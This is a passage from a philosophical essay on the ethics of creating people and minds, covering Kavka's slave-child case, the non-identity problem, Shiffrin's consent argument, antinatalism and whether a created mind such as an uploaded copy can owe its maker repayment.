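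People have children to inherit a title, to help in the shop, or to look after them in old age, and few of us think all these parents have acted wrongly. Kavka's rule condemns them only if they treat the child's creation "merely" as a means. It is hard to say what more they would have to do without mentioning the child's prospects. Presumably they must also care how his life will go and make sure it is tolerable. So the rule against exploitation seems to need some account of what a tolerable life is.

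Kavka's other idea could supply one. He calls a life restricted if it seriously lacks one or more of the main things that usually make human lives valuable, even if the person living it finds it worth living. A slave's life is restricted because he lacks freedom. If there is always a moral reason against creating a restricted life, the couple had such a reason, and wanting a yacht was a poor excuse for ignoring it. The travellers had the same reason. The boy who grew up free did not have a restricted life, so he can complain only of the risk.

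But the children of enslaved parents had restricted lives too. A defender can answer that the reason against creating restricted lives can be outweighed, and that wanting a family is a weightier reason than wanting a boat. I think this helps, but it permits too much in other cases. If the couple had needed the $50,000 for an operation to save the woman's life, their reason would have been at least as weighty as the wish for a family, so it seems they could permissibly have conceived a slave to pay the surgeon. Many people would pity that couple and still think they had done something terrible. It is also unclear how much a life must lack to count as restricted. Some serious disabilities would probably qualify, and disabled people have good reason to resent a principle that puts their parents' decision in the same class as the slaveholder's contract.

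In the discussion under her post, Kazez tries to make her case without any threshold. She argues that the parents knowingly cause the bad things in the boy's life, and that a life barely worth living is too small a benefit to justify them. A commenter objects that she is counting the misery twice, since someone who calls the boy's life worth living has already weighed it against the good. Kazez answers by supposing that the boy will have a billion horrible moments, and a billion and one moments that are just as good as the others are bad. She still thinks this surplus is too small to justify causing so much misery. She imagines skipping her own medicine, alternating between wildly fun and wildly nasty, and leaving her children with one more minute of fun than of misery. Nobody would accept the extra minute as an excuse. But I think the medicine example is misleading. Her children exist either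 way and would have been happier if she had taken the medicine, so she harms them in the ordinary sense. The boy's parents could not have made him happier by refusing the contract, because he would then never have existed.

### Rights, and whether the boy has waived them

One response to these difficulties is to stop weighing good against bad. James Woodward argued in 1986 that one can wrong a person by violating his rights even if he is better off on balance. In his example, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an airline agent refuses to sell Smith a ticket because of Smith's race. The plane then crashes and everyone aboard dies. The refusal saved Smith's life, but the agent still wronged him. Everyone also has a right not to be a slave, so on Woodward's view the couple wronged the boy by creating him when somebody was bound to violate that right.

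Smith's case shows that a wrong need not leave its victim worse off overall. It shows less about creation, because Smith already existed and the agent violated his right himself. The slaveholder, rather than the couple, violates the boy's right not to be a slave. To blame the couple for conceiving him, Woodward needs a further duty not to create somebody whose rights others will violate. Such a duty would seem to apply to enslaved parents as well. Anyone who attributes the wrong done to their children to the slaveholders and the society that protected them, as the commenter who accused Kazez of counting twice also suggests, should be ready to say the same about the boy.

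I think the couple differ from enslaved parents because they arranged the violation. They agreed to supply a slave and conceived him for money, whereas enslaved parents only foresaw what others would do to their children and could not stop it. The couple's fault would then lie in their partnership with the slaveholder. This would also explain why the travellers, who foresaw their child's slavery but did not arrange it, seem reckless rather than outrageous.

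Parfit objects to rights-based explanations because the boy would not regret what the couple did. If violating my right was the only way to benefit me, and I am glad it was done, perhaps I have waived the right, or would have if anyone could have asked me. Surgeons may cut open an unconscious patient who needs an immediate heart operation, and nobody accuses them of violating his right against injury. Philosophers dispute whether such hypothetical consent can ever justify a harm, and Seana Shiffrin denies that it can when the benefit merely improves a life. But even if it justifies the operation, it does not justify keeping the boy in slavery. The surgeon had to cut the patient to save him, whereas nobody has to enslave the boy to keep him alive. He could therefore waive a complaint about his conception and still demand his freedom.

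Velleman (2008), in *Persons in Prospect*, doubts that a waiver obtained in this way is valid even for the conception. Normally, a person who holds a right can either waive it or insist on it, hoping that the other party will respect it or at least owe her an apology. If he makes clear that he will never respect it, she may waive it because holding on to it only to protest seems petty. But he cannot release himself from an obligation just by announcing that he will not fulfil it. If a child's parents could never have given *him* a better start, it was never possible to fulfil his right. Velleman concludes that the child's waiver is less voluntary than an ordinary one, because he has fewer alternatives, and that its validity is questionable.

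### The start that parents owe a child

Velleman's positive view begins from the helplessness of human infants. A cat is born ready for most of what will make its life good, while a child needs many years of daily help to learn it. Being born is therefore a predicament as well as an opportunity. He compares parents to someone who pushes a child into the deep end of a swimming pool. Everybody nearby ought to help, but the person who pushed has the main duty to get the child out, and he should have considered beforehand whether he was willing to go in.

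Velleman infers from this that a child has a right to be born into good enough circumstances. Whether circumstances are good enough depends on whether the parents showed proper regard for the importance of a human life in deciding to start one, not on the child's level of happiness or on whether the same child could have had more. The couple plainly did not show this regard, because they took money to conceive a child who would be a slave.

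Velleman also explains why the boy's gladness does not settle whether his parents were right to conceive him. The boy is attached to his own existence because he already has it. His parents could not have acted for the sake of that attachment, since before the conception there was nobody in particular to have it. But they knew when they decided that any child they conceived would be a slave, and that was a reason not to conceive. Velleman thinks a child can consistently say that he is glad to have been born but "you were wrong to have a child in my case".

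Velleman compares the couple's plan to a false promise. Suppose I promise to help you with a risky project, knowing that I will not. My promise gives you the courage to start, and you end up glad that you did. I have still wronged you by breaking the promise, and I cannot justify making it by saying that you are glad. Velleman argues that parents who conceive a child while planning not to give him what they will owe him are in a worse position, because the child did not choose to begin his life.

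This seems to me the best account of how the boy himself can have a complaint about his creation, and it also gives a clear answer about the boy who grew up free. Velleman holds that disregard for human life in general can wrong whoever it happens to affect, even if it doesn't harm his interests. His example is officials who save money on public safety and so cause the death of a man who was about to die of an illness anyway. The free boy could similarly say that his parents were prepared to let their child be a slave, and that he was that child.

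The weakness of Velleman's argument is that he states the parents' duty in more than one way. If a child must have a good enough start, enslaved parents could not provide one and apparently should have had no children. If parents must give the best start they can give to any child, enslaved parents may have fulfilled the duty. But then other parents would have to choose whichever child they could give the best start, which comes close to the requirement that Kazez rules out. Velleman's standard also leads him to condemn anonymous sperm and egg donation, because he thinks children need to know and be raised by their biological parents. Many readers who agree with him about the slave will disagree with him about donation. And because the argument starts from human infancy, it is unclear how much of it applies to a mind that is fully trained from the start, like the lawyer's copy.

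### Whether the couple wronged the boy at all

David Boonin accepts the non-identity argument's conclusion that creating a person is not wrong if his life is worth living and he could not have had a better one. He thinks we should give up our intuition to the contrary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he explains that intuition as a kind of confusion. A choice that leads to someone having a bad life nearly always makes that person worse off. The slave child is a rare exception, but we find it hard to keep in mind why, so we react as if the couple had enslaved a free child.

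David Heyd goes further and thinks that comparing a life with never existing makes no sense, so creating a person cannot harm that person, even if their life is worse than nothing. He thinks such acts fall outside the ordinary categories of right and wrong, so he does not call them permissible.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies to Boonin that people who have studied these cases for decades, with the relevant distinction clearly in mind, still judge that something wrong has happened. That is a fair reply to the suggestion that we are simply muddled, but it does not show that we object to the boy's *creation*. In Kavka's story the couple also strike a bargain with a slaveholder, encourage his trade, and hand over a baby who could have gone free. Without these acts, the reaction changes. If a couple conceived a child for no money, in a village they could not leave and where raiders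 were certain to seize him at eighteen, I would feel sorry for them, and perhaps think they should not have done it, but I would not be outraged.

So Boonin's position is easier to accept than it first seems. He can condemn the bargain, the sale and the slavery, and deny only that conceiving the boy was a further wrong to him. The claim that creation is unproblematic would then still hold if "creating" means only conceiving the boy, and not also setting the terms on which he lives afterwards. But Hanson's rule does cover those terms, because it lets the maker choose slavery as the method of payment. Boonin's argument doesn't support that part of the rule, since once the boy exists, he would be better off free.

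We can also criticise the couple without supposing that the boy has a complaint. People who conceive a child in order to sell him lack the attitudes we expect of parents, and some philosophers think the wrong lies in lacking those attitudes rather than in any effect on the child. If they are right, an act can be wrong even when nobody has a complaint, and the claim's last premise is false. But I doubt that the couple's attitudes are all that is wrong here. We want parents to have such attitudes largely because of what happens to children whose parents lack them, and this child becomes a slave.

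### A free child who owes $50,000

Suppose instead that the man with the $50,000 is a moneylender. The couple take the money, buy the yacht, conceive the boy and bring him up kindly. The boy is free, but at eighteen he owes the moneylender $50,000. At 5% interest, he could clear the debt in twenty years by paying about $4,000 a year. If interest has accrued since his birth, he owes about $120,000, and the payments come to nearly $9,700 a year.

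Nobody has violated his right not to be a slave, as long as he can leave a job, move away and keep what he earns above the payments. Payments of $4,000 a year hardly restrict his life in Kavka's sense, though payments of $9,700 may if he earns little. The objection from exploitation is unchanged, since his parents conceived him to buy a yacht and now he is paying for it. On Velleman's view they have done most of what they owe him, though he could fairly ask why a child of theirs had to start life $50,000 in debt for something no child needed.

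The lawyer's copy at least runs on the hardware her loan bought, whereas the boy's loan bought only his parents' willingness to conceive him. If the $50,000 had paid for fertility treatment his parents needed to conceive him, his debt would look more like hers. Even then, I expect most people would say that parents who want a child should pay for the treatment themselves.

If the boy complains about being conceived, the couple can repeat the non-identity argument that he would not exist without the loan. But once he exists, they could sell the yacht and repay the loan, and the same boy would be better off. If they keep the yacht, they harm him in the ordinary sense, because they leave him worse off than he would otherwise be. They can't excuse this by saying that they would never have had him if they had expected to repay the loan themselves, just as I can't excuse my false promise by saying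 that you were glad to have started the project.

We usually expect such payments to go to the person who was created. McMahan describes a doctor who carelessly tells a couple that they carry no genetic risk, and they then conceive a child with a cognitive disability. With a competent doctor, they would have had a different child. McMahan says most of us nevertheless believe that the doctor should pay damages, partly to improve the child's life. The boy's grievance is milder, but it would be strange if he had to pay the people who profited from making him. The moneylender has a good claim against the couple, who asked for his money and spent it. If he collects from the boy instead, the boy should be able to recover the money from the couple.

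## Gold dropped on people who could not be asked

Nobody could ask the slaveholder's boy whether he was willing to be born, and the lawyer's copy could not sign her own loan. A defender of the claim may say both would have agreed if asked. Hypothetical consent is hard to assess for people who do not exist yet. In *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999), the philosopher Seana Shiffrin tested it on people who already exist.

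A man she calls Wealthy wants to share his fortune with the people of a neighbouring island. They don't need the money, and he can't contact them. He flies over and drops a hundred cubes of gold bullion, taking care not to hit anyone but knowing that a cube could maim or kill. Most of those who find the gold are surprised and pleased. One cube breaks the arm of a man called Unlucky. He ends up rich, accepts that he is better off overall, and is in a way glad it happened. But he isn't sure he would have said yes if Wealthy had been able to ask him first.

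Unlucky can hold both attitudes because they concern different things. When he looks back, he compares having the gold and a broken arm with having neither, but beforehand he would have had to consider the risk that a falling block of metal might break his arm or his skull. Suppose a gambler secretly enters a sleeping man in a game of Russian roulette with an enormous prize, and the man survives. He may be delighted with the money, but it would be absurd to infer that he would have agreed to play. Asking the winners how they feel is a poor way to judge the game, because a man who lost would not be alive to complain.

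Unlucky exists throughout, so puzzles about non-existence do not explain why his later ratification differs from prior consent. Even if he were wholeheartedly glad afterwards, he would not have consented beforehand. Singh (2018), in *The Hypothetical Consent Objection to Anti-Natalism*, treats consent as a transaction in which one person gives another the right to do something that only the first was previously free to do. Endorsement is an attitude that a person can have alone. Unlucky may therefore endorse what was done to him without ever having consented to it, just as people under duress sometimes consent to things they do not endorse.

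### Harm for the sake of a benefit

Like Wealthy, a rescuer who breaks a drowning woman's arm while pulling her out of the water injures someone without asking and leaves her better off, yet hardly anyone blames him. Shiffrin thinks the cases differ because the rescuer prevents a greater harm, while Wealthy gives a pure benefit, meaning an improvement that does not consist in removing or preventing a harm. Her examples include an exceptional memory, twenty extra IQ points and the ability to drink immoderately without side effects. It would be wrong to break a patient's arm without consent to give her any of these. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's teaching notes, *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’*, you may burn a man's arm to avoid burning his face, but probably not to make his face staggeringly attractive.

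Singh turns these judgements into a principle. You may knowingly do someone more than trivial harm without her consent if and only if you reasonably expect to save her from some other harm, and the harm you do is the smaller of the two.

Creating a person does not meet this condition, because nobody is in danger before she exists. Parents who conceive a child give her illness, injury, grief and eventually death along with everything good in life, but they do not save her from anything worse. They are therefore more like Wealthy than like the rescuer.

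This argument also avoids the non-identity problem, because it does not depend on whether the person is worse off than she would otherwise have been. Shiffrin counts conditions such as broken limbs, pain, disability and death as harms in themselves. They all put a person's life in conflict with her will, so that she endures it instead of directing it. On this view, the slave boy's parents can have harmed him even though no better life was available to him.

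The gold case may be persuasive partly because of details that have little to do with pure benefits. The MIT notes point out that Wealthy risks killing people, which we would condemn even if no cube hit anyone. If the worst possible injury were a broken arm, his flight would look less outrageous. The notes also suggest that money and bodily injury may be too different to weigh against each other, so there may be no fact about whether Unlucky is better off overall. That doubt applies equally to a life that contains great love and great pain.

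The notes also raise the possibility that harm and benefit lie on one scale but a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. Suppose it counts ten times as much. Twenty IQ points may not be worth ten broken arms, in which case the surgeon should leave the patient alone. But Pummer's Amy has sixty years of happiness and six months of suffering, a ratio of 120 to 1, so creating her would easily be justified. McMahan (2024) defends a view of this kind in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*. He thinks there is a reason to create people who will be well off, though it is weaker than the reason against creating people who will be equally badly off, and that this supports the view that having children is generally permissible.

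Shiffrin answers that the main issue is who accepts the injury, not the size of the weight. A person may reasonably accept a broken arm in return for gold, but it does not follow that somebody else may accept it for her, however good the trade.

### What Wealthy owes Unlucky

Shiffrin's argument seems to lead to antinatalism, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-Natalism* defines as the view that it is always or usually impermissible to procreate. But she holds only that procreation is wrong if the parents do not commit themselves to sharing or relieving the burdens their child will bear. Similarly, Wealthy ought to pay for Unlucky's treatment and cannot say that the gold already covers it.

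She thinks this explains why the law makes parents support their children. According to the MIT notes, she argues that if procreation were morally unproblematic, biological parents would have no more duty than anyone else to make sure their children are cared for. Almost everybody accepts that parents do have a greater duty, and she takes this as evidence that procreation is morally problematic.

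Shiffrin also thinks parents owe something to their child, whereas Hanson's creature repays its maker. If Wealthy billed Unlucky for the gold, Nozick's objection to charging people for a book they didn't request would apply, and the gold also broke Unlucky's arm. His ability to pay would show only that the gold was valuable.

An English court has come close to Shiffrin's view of liability. McMahan's *Compensation for Wrongful Life?* discusses Evie Toombes, a successful show jumper with spina bifida who sued her mother's doctor in 2021. She said he had failed to give her mother the standard advice to take folic acid for some months before conceiving. The doctor denied her most important factual claims, but the judge accepted them and found him liable. Toombes's own lawyers conceded that, with proper advice, her mother would have waited and had a different child. Nobody disputed that Toombes's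 life was well worth living.

McMahan agrees that the doctor, if the facts were as she said, acted wrongly, because there is a reason to bring about the better-off of two possible children. But he cannot see how the court's reasoning entitles Toombes to damages, since she is the accidental beneficiary of the doctor's negligence. Shiffrin could say that spina bifida harms Toombes whether or not she could have existed without it, and that whoever is responsible for a harm owes something to the person who suffers it. But this explanation also makes ordinary parents liable for ordinary misfortunes. Shiffrin accepts that and expects few lawsuits, partly because most families already provide enough and people seldom demand everything their relatives owe them.

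Singh doubts that compensation can do as much as Shiffrin hopes. Wealthy may be required to pay for the broken arm, and doing so may reflect well on him, but paying afterwards does not make it permissible to have dropped the gold. If he needed the islanders' consent, compensating them does not replace it.

### Why consent is hard to presume

Shiffrin does allow rescuers to rely on hypothetical consent. When someone needs saving from a greater harm and we know nothing particular about her wishes, we presume that she would agree, unless there is evidence to the contrary. When we would be harming her to give her a pure benefit, we presume that she would not. Shiffrin also asks what standard Wealthy's guess about Unlucky would have to meet: "that his consent is certain? rationally required? likely?" Creation is an especially poor candidate for presumed consent, in her view, for these reasons:

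1. If nobody acts, nobody suffers a harm.
2. The harms that come with life may be severe.
3. Nobody can leave life except at great cost.
4. The imagined consent does not draw on features of the person who will bear the results.

A surgeon has to guess what an unconscious patient would want, because she may die if he waits for her to wake. Wealthy could have stayed at home without making anyone poorer, and a couple who don't have a child leave nobody in need of help. Life can also bring harms much worse than a broken arm, and some of them, such as illness and death, come to almost everyone. Unlucky could throw his gold into the sea the same afternoon, but a person who does not want her life can give it up only by dying, which is usually terrible for her to do and for others to live with.

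The point about features of the person depends on Singh's distinction between two kinds of hypothetical consent. Subjective consent is what a particular individual would accept, given her own aims. Doctors rely on it when they learn that an unconscious patient has always refused blood transfusions. Objective consent is what anyone ought to accept, whatever their aims. Parents know something about the family and neighbourhood their child will be born into, but little about what she will want. Singh notes that siblings often want very different things, and that children often disappoint their parents' expectations. So if parents are to rely on hypothetical consent at all, it will probably have to be the objective kind.

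### A consent that nobody could give

One quick reply is that consent cannot be required where nobody could give it. *A Cursory Rejection of Anti-Natalism*, by the economist Bryan Caplan, points out that people can neither consent nor refuse before they exist, so one could as easily permit creating them unless they refuse as forbid it unless they consent. He rejects both rules because each fixes the answer in advance, and he proposes that creating people is permissible as long as they would consent.

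Caplan is right that the impossibility of asking doesn't favour either side, but creating someone still needs a justification. A surgeon may not give an unconscious patient a beautiful tattoo just because he can't ask whether she wants one. He can always comply with the rule against tattooing her by doing nothing, and people can always comply with Shiffrin's principle by not having children. If that is too much to ask of them, the reason must be that having children is valuable enough to justify the risk, which is a different argument from the impossibility of asking.

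The reply then depends on the claim that people *would* consent, and the best evidence for that is how many are glad to be alive. Suppose this evidence is reliable and 95% of people would have agreed to be created. If a thousand couples each have a child on this basis, 950 of the children would have agreed and 50 would not. A surgeon who faced the same proportions among a thousand unconscious patients should still operate, because waiting would kill 950 people who wanted to live. But if the couples have no children, they spare the 50 and, on most views, deprive nobody. Only someone who thinks, as Persson does, that never existing is a loss to the other 950 can count failing to create them as the same kind of mistake as creating the 50.

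So a high rate of approval supports creation, though less strongly than it supports surgery. Most of us would think worse of parents who expected their child to be among the 50 than of parents who had good grounds for expecting otherwise, and Shiffrin's reasons do not show that this difference is unimportant.

Singh offers a case in which presumed consent seems to justify harming people for a pure benefit. A tour group is asleep on a train through a rainforest when the guide sees an extraordinary sunset. He has no time to wake them individually, so he presses a button that sends a mild electric current through every seat and bunk, and they wake with a start in time to see the last of the light. Anyone who complained afterwards would seem ungrateful. But if the current were strong enough to risk burns and scars, the guide could no longer assume that everyone would agree. Singh concludes that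 presumed consent can justify harming people for a pure benefit only when the harm is trivial, whereas the harms of life are serious, long-lasting and hard to escape.

This comparison is a little unfair to parents, because Singh raises the voltage but keeps the sunset the same. A life contains far more good than one sunset, and a defender may say that the harm we can presume someone would accept grows with the benefit. Singh admits that the analogy is imperfect, because being born is not like waking up in the middle of a journey, and that no other human activity resembles procreation very closely. Even so, we can't assume that someone would consent to whatever harm comes with a benefit just because the benefit is wonderful.

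### Parents as proxies

If the child cannot consent, perhaps her parents can consent for her. Pruss (2026) observes in *Antinatalism and proxy consent* that when a young patient cannot make a medical decision, doctors turn first to the parents. The parents' agreement to have the child might therefore be enough.

An antinatalist may object that nobody can consent on behalf of someone who does not exist. Pruss replies that by the same reasoning nobody could violate the autonomy of someone who does not exist, and he thinks both claims are false. If someone builds a robot that will lie dormant for 25 years and then forcibly perform cosmetic surgery on a random twenty-year-old, the builder violates the autonomy of a person who is not yet born. A couple who expect to have more children could also consent on their behalf, by signing a form today that allows surgeons to amputate a gangrenous leg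 from any child the couple have now or later.

Another objection is that parents may decide for a child but not for the adult she will become. Pruss answers that parents may consent to a child's amputation, even though it lasts for life. He adds that the objection would permit a couple to have a child if all their children would die painlessly at the age of four, but not if the children would grow up, which seems absurd.

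These answers show that proxies can act for people who do not exist yet. They don't show that proxies may accept serious harm for the sake of a pure benefit, because amputating a gangrenous leg prevents a harm, the child's death. Pruss stipulates that the child is unconscious and would die without pain, but Shiffrin counts death itself as a harm. She can therefore let the parents authorize the amputation and still object to their having the child.

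Everyday family life provides better evidence for Pruss. Parents drive babies on motorways to reach a beach and let six-year-olds ski, accepting a small risk of death or a broken leg for the sake of fun. Nobody would let a stranger make such choices for a child. So parents apparently have some authority to trade harm for pure benefits, though not enough to break a daughter's arm for twenty IQ points. Rivka Weinberg goes further, arguing that paternalism justifies procreation because children have no right to be consulted. Singh replies that a serious harm needs an adequate justification whether or not the victim has that right.

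Parents' authority also seems to depend on their looking after the child's interests and bearing much of the burden. Few people would accept a proxy who stood to profit from the operation. That disqualifies the couple with the yacht, and probably also a factory that builds a mind to collect the debts it will owe. The uploaded lawyer is a much better proxy than either, because he gains nothing from the copy.

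### Whether it is paternalistic to refuse

Some writers argue the reverse, that declining to create people for their own good disregards their wishes. Siscoe (2023) began an exchange about this in a Prindle Institute magazine with *Is Anti-Natalism Objectionably Paternalistic?* She defines paternalism as interfering with another person's freedom in order to promote that person's perceived good. Most people, including many who suffer greatly, do not wish they had never existed, and she sees no reason to expect future people to differ. An antinatalist who decides that future people are better off not existing therefore risks contradicting their strongly held desires.

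Rossi (2023), in *If Anti-Natalism Is Objectionably Paternalistic, Then So Is Family Planning*, responds with the example of a devout Catholic couple who use the rhythm method to put off having children until they can give them a stable home. Because they wait, someone who would presumably have wanted to exist never will. By Siscoe's standard the couple are objectionably paternalistic, but even the Catholic Church approves of some family planning. Rossi also argues that overriding a strong desire isn't enough to make paternalism objectionable, because a parent may stop a small child from playing hopscotch on the edge of a roof, however much the child wants to. Paternalism is objectionable, on Rossi's account, when it prevents people from acting as they are entitled to act, so Siscoe would need to show that future people have a *right* to exist.

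Schantz (2023), in *Anti-Natalism, Harm, and Objectionable Paternalism*, criticises both. He thinks Rossi puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. If a patient refuses dialysis, her doctors should have to justify forcing it on her, and she should not have to justify refusing. He also notes that paternalism is rarely meant to make people's lives as good as possible. We make children stay at school, but do not force a gifted child to do the work that would turn her into a brilliant civil rights lawyer.

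This last observation supports Shiffrin, and Singh makes the same point about smoking and education. The paternalism most of us accept prevents harm, so it is no precedent for imposing harm to give someone a pure benefit. And a person who is never created has no freedom to restrict and no desires to frustrate. So Rossi's couple owes nobody an apology, and neither does a factory that leaves a design unbuilt. Siscoe's evidence about what people want still matters to people deciding whether to have a child, because it bears on how the child is likely to feel.

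Defenders of the consent argument are not persuaded by these replies. In *On the Consent-Based Argument for Anti-Natalism*, Magnusson (2026) considers the appeals to paternalism, inferred consent and compensation, and finds each less convincing than it first appears. The MIT notes suggest a blunter response: we may be more confident that ordinary parents do nothing wrong than that Shiffrin's premises are true. That seems reasonable for ordinary parents, but the confidence comes from long experience of families in which parents love and support their children, so little of it carries over to someone who builds minds for profit.

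### A copy who can leave whenever she likes

Unlike a human child, an uploaded mind might have a maker who knows its psychology in advance, and it might be able to stop existing easily and without pain. Both differences matter to Shiffrin's reasons.

Singh considers what would change if Wealthy knew the islanders so well that he could be nearly certain each would accept the risk. Singh thinks dropping the gold might still be wrong, but we might judge Wealthy's liability differently. The lawyer knows her copy better than Wealthy could know any islander. Until she and her copy diverge, that knowledge largely removes the objection that the imagined consent ignores the person who will bear the results.

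If the copy could switch herself off at any time without asking anyone, leaving would be less of a burden for her, and no severe harm would have to last. A careful maker could run her for an hour, ask whether she wants to go on, and expect the worst outcome to be an hour's distress. That is much closer to the mild shock on the train than to the harms of a human life. Singh says that if the harms of a typical life were trivial enough, even many antinatalists would arguably allow procreation. Chomanski (2021), in *Anti-natalism and the Creation of Artificial Minds*, likewise argues that antinatalists can accept the creation of some possible conscious machines.

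David Benatar, the best-known antinatalist, argues from an asymmetry between the absence of pain and the absence of pleasure. According to *Future minds are not a challenge to anti‐natalism* (2023), his argument implies that creating someone is unjustified if she will suffer any harm at all, so an hour's distress would be enough to rule out creating the copy.

A painless exit may also be more harmful than it seems. Shiffrin lists death as a harm, though followers of Epicurus would disagree. As with eviction, a copy has less to lose by stopping after an hour than after ten years, but after an hour she knows very little about how her life will go, so she is least able to judge whether to stop. The exit doesn't protect her if somebody else controls the switch, or if her maker has built her so that she would never want to use it.

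Neither change affects Shiffrin's first reason, since nobody would suffer if the lawyer declined to be copied. But this shows only that the copy isn't needed, which looks like a weak objection when the person created would almost certainly agree and can leave early with little hardship.

If the copy stays, she may herself give what philosophers call tacit consent. Singh describes a lecturer who asks whether anyone objects to her running a few minutes over. When nobody speaks or gets up, she can infer that the students agree. A copy who could easily leave and does not may likewise consent to continuing to exist, though not to having been made or to the loan.

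## A person who is glad to have been born

A copy who could easily leave but stays shows that she would rather go on. Many people go further and are glad that their parents had them. This is the ordinary form of ex-post ratification, and it seems to support the claim strongly because it comes from the person with the best right to complain.

### What gladness can seem to justify

In "Abortion and the Golden Rule" (1975), R. M. Hare extended the rule that we should do to others as we wish them to do to us. He argued that we should also do to others what we are glad was done to us. A woman who is glad that nobody ended the pregnancy that produced her therefore has a reason not to end a pregnancy that would produce someone with a life like hers. Hare saw that the argument applies before conception too. People are also glad that their parents did not use contraception the night they were conceived,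 so the rule gives them some reason to have children. He thought other reasons could outweigh this one.

But being glad that something happened isn't always a reason to do it again. A woman whose grandparents met in a refugee camp may be glad of the war that sent them there, since she would not exist without it, but she has no reason to start another. Hare could answer that wars hurt other people, while a couple who conceive a child need not hurt anyone. That is fair, but it means the couple's act must pass some test besides the child's gladness.

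*It's Good To Create Happy People* quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who argues from gratitude against neutrality, the half of the procreation asymmetry that concerns happy lives. He imagines that a man called Wilbur has the use of a machine that can create Carlsmith in particular, and can show Wilbur beforehand what Carlsmith's life would contain. Running it would take a few unpleasant hours of paperwork and adjusting instruments, when Wilbur could walk to a nice café instead. Wilbur sees the friendships, the music, the boredom and the pain, and gives up his walk. Carlsmith says he would thank Wilbur as he would thank someone who had saved his life, and would even pay him if Wilbur would take the money. Carlsmith then imagines standing at the machine himself. If he saw that a man called Michael would love being alive, he thinks he would have a weighty reason to give up his own walk.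 He doesn't claim that he would owe this to Michael, or that he would wrong Michael by going to the café.

The payment condition seems most plausible in this case, because the created person pays gladly. Hanson also lists gratitude among the ways a creature could repay its maker. But gratitude usually depends on the benefactor's motive. Wilbur gave up his afternoon for Carlsmith's sake, whereas the couple in Kavka's story wanted a yacht, and it would be odd for the slave boy to thank them even if he is glad to exist. A factory that builds minds to collect payment from them is more like the couple than like Wilbur. Repayment out of gratitude seems most fitting when the maker was not counting on it.

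Rivka Weinberg uses gladness for a more modest purpose. According to *To be or not to be?*, an account of her views, she imagines that humans create intelligent, emotional beings called Peeps. Like us, they have moments of great joy and great despair. Even during a terrible struggle, a Peep who is asked whether it would prefer not to exist insists that it is still happy to exist. The antinatalist David Benatar thinks life contains more pain than pleasure, so he must say that the humans were wrong to create the Peeps. Weinberg expects most of us to disagree, because the Peeps are best placed to judge whether their lives are worthwhile.

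It matters that the Peeps give this answer in hard moments, when a passing good mood cannot explain it. Their answer would count for less if someone had programmed them to give it whatever happened. But Weinberg does not conclude that people may create anyone who will be glad. In *Between Sisyphus's Rock and a Warm and Fuzzy Place*, she writes that "no one needs to exist," and she does not let parents excuse a reckless decision by saying that the child would otherwise never have lived. She asks them to imagine bearing the child's risks themselves, and to consider whether it would be rational to accept those risks to have a child. They can answer this before there is a child to approve or disapprove.

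### Approval that exists only after the choice

When parents take a child to live abroad, the child exists whether they go or stay, and could later be glad or sorry about either choice. But when a couple decide to have a daughter, their decision creates the only person who could later approve or disapprove of it as the one created. If they decide not to have her, she will never exist to object.

Ratification still has some value, because the daughter might instead wish that her parents had never had her. But if she is glad to have been born, that does not show that remaining childless would have been a mistake. A survey of billions of glad people would not show this either, because it would include only people whose parents had them.

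We can judge that it would be wrong to create Pummer's Zeke, who would suffer for sixty years, before he exists to complain. This makes it hard to accept that a person's attitudes and welfare should not count until she exists. *Against Anti-natalism* argues that we can see the harms and benefits of existing only when we consider the possible future in which the person exists, and we consider that future when we worry about Zeke. Someone who dismisses Eve's sixty happy years because she does not exist yet must explain why Zeke's misery should count.

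*A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* (Earl 2017) defines moral actualism as the view that we have moral reasons regarding the welfare and rights only of actual people, meaning those who have existed, do exist or will exist. A difficulty for this intuitive view is that whether a person is actual sometimes depends on the act we are judging.

Suppose a woman will receive $100 if she presses the button that creates Zeke. Whichever choice she makes, she should have made the other. If she presses the button, Zeke exists, so his suffering counts and she has acted wrongly. If she doesn't, Zeke never exists, so his suffering gives her no reason to refrain. Only the $100 counts, and she should have pressed it.

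Suppose that she must pay $100 to create Eve. Whichever she chooses, she will have done the right thing. If she pays, Eve exists, and Eve's sixty happy years can easily justify the expense. If she doesn't pay, she avoids a pointless expense, because Eve never exists.

In both cases, whether it is right for the woman to create someone depends on whether she does it, so she cannot use actualism to decide. Li's example of Bing showed the same dependence in the value of outcomes. The Eve case also shows why the claim can seem self-confirming. A maker who creates a glad mind can point to its gladness, and if the maker creates no one, nobody exists to whom the maker owes a justification.

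Earl avoids these reversals by counting people as merely possible for as long as their existence depends on our future choices. Actualism's verdicts are then stable, but they imply that Zeke's misery is no reason against creating him. If we reject actualism and count everyone who might exist, we seem to have a reason to create Eve. Earl therefore says that the procreation asymmetry appears to be in trouble whether or not actualism is true. He discusses Melinda Roberts's solution, which is to count everyone but not every loss. She counts the loss Zeke would suffer in living a miserable life, but not the loss Eve would suffer in never living. Earl accepts Johann Frick's criticism that Roberts supports this distinction only with the intuitions she is trying to defend.

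A defender of the claim can argue that we can foresee that a glad mind will not complain about having been created. This is a better argument than saying that nobody had a complaint when the maker pressed the button, which would also be true of Zeke. It answers an objection to creating the mind, but she needs a further argument, such as Carlsmith's, to show that the mind's gladness was a reason for creating it.

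### The girl who could have waited

In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) asks what future gladness proves, using Parfit's case of a fourteen-year-old girl who could wait to have a baby. The girl reasons that she should conceive now because, if she does, she will be glad she did it. Her prediction is probably correct, since she will love the child and will not wish that she had waited.

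People use reasoning of this form every day, although it looks bad here. Harman describes deciding one evening whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She realised that if she worked she would be glad the next day, and concluded that she should work. Some failures of such reasoning are easy to explain. A drug might make someone happy with choices that ruin her, or misleading evidence might convince an explorer that an expensive trip had been worthwhile. The girl's later gladness has neither flaw, because it is reasonable for a mother to be glad that her son exists.

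Harman proposes a principle, Reflection for Desires, that would make the reasoning work. Suppose a person reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer something, and that she will not then be in a worse position to know the facts or evaluate them. According to the principle, she should prefer it now. Some philosophers accept a similar principle about beliefs. If you know that tomorrow, with more evidence, you will reasonably be confident that a bridge is unsafe, you should be confident of it today, because you already know what your better-informed self will conclude.

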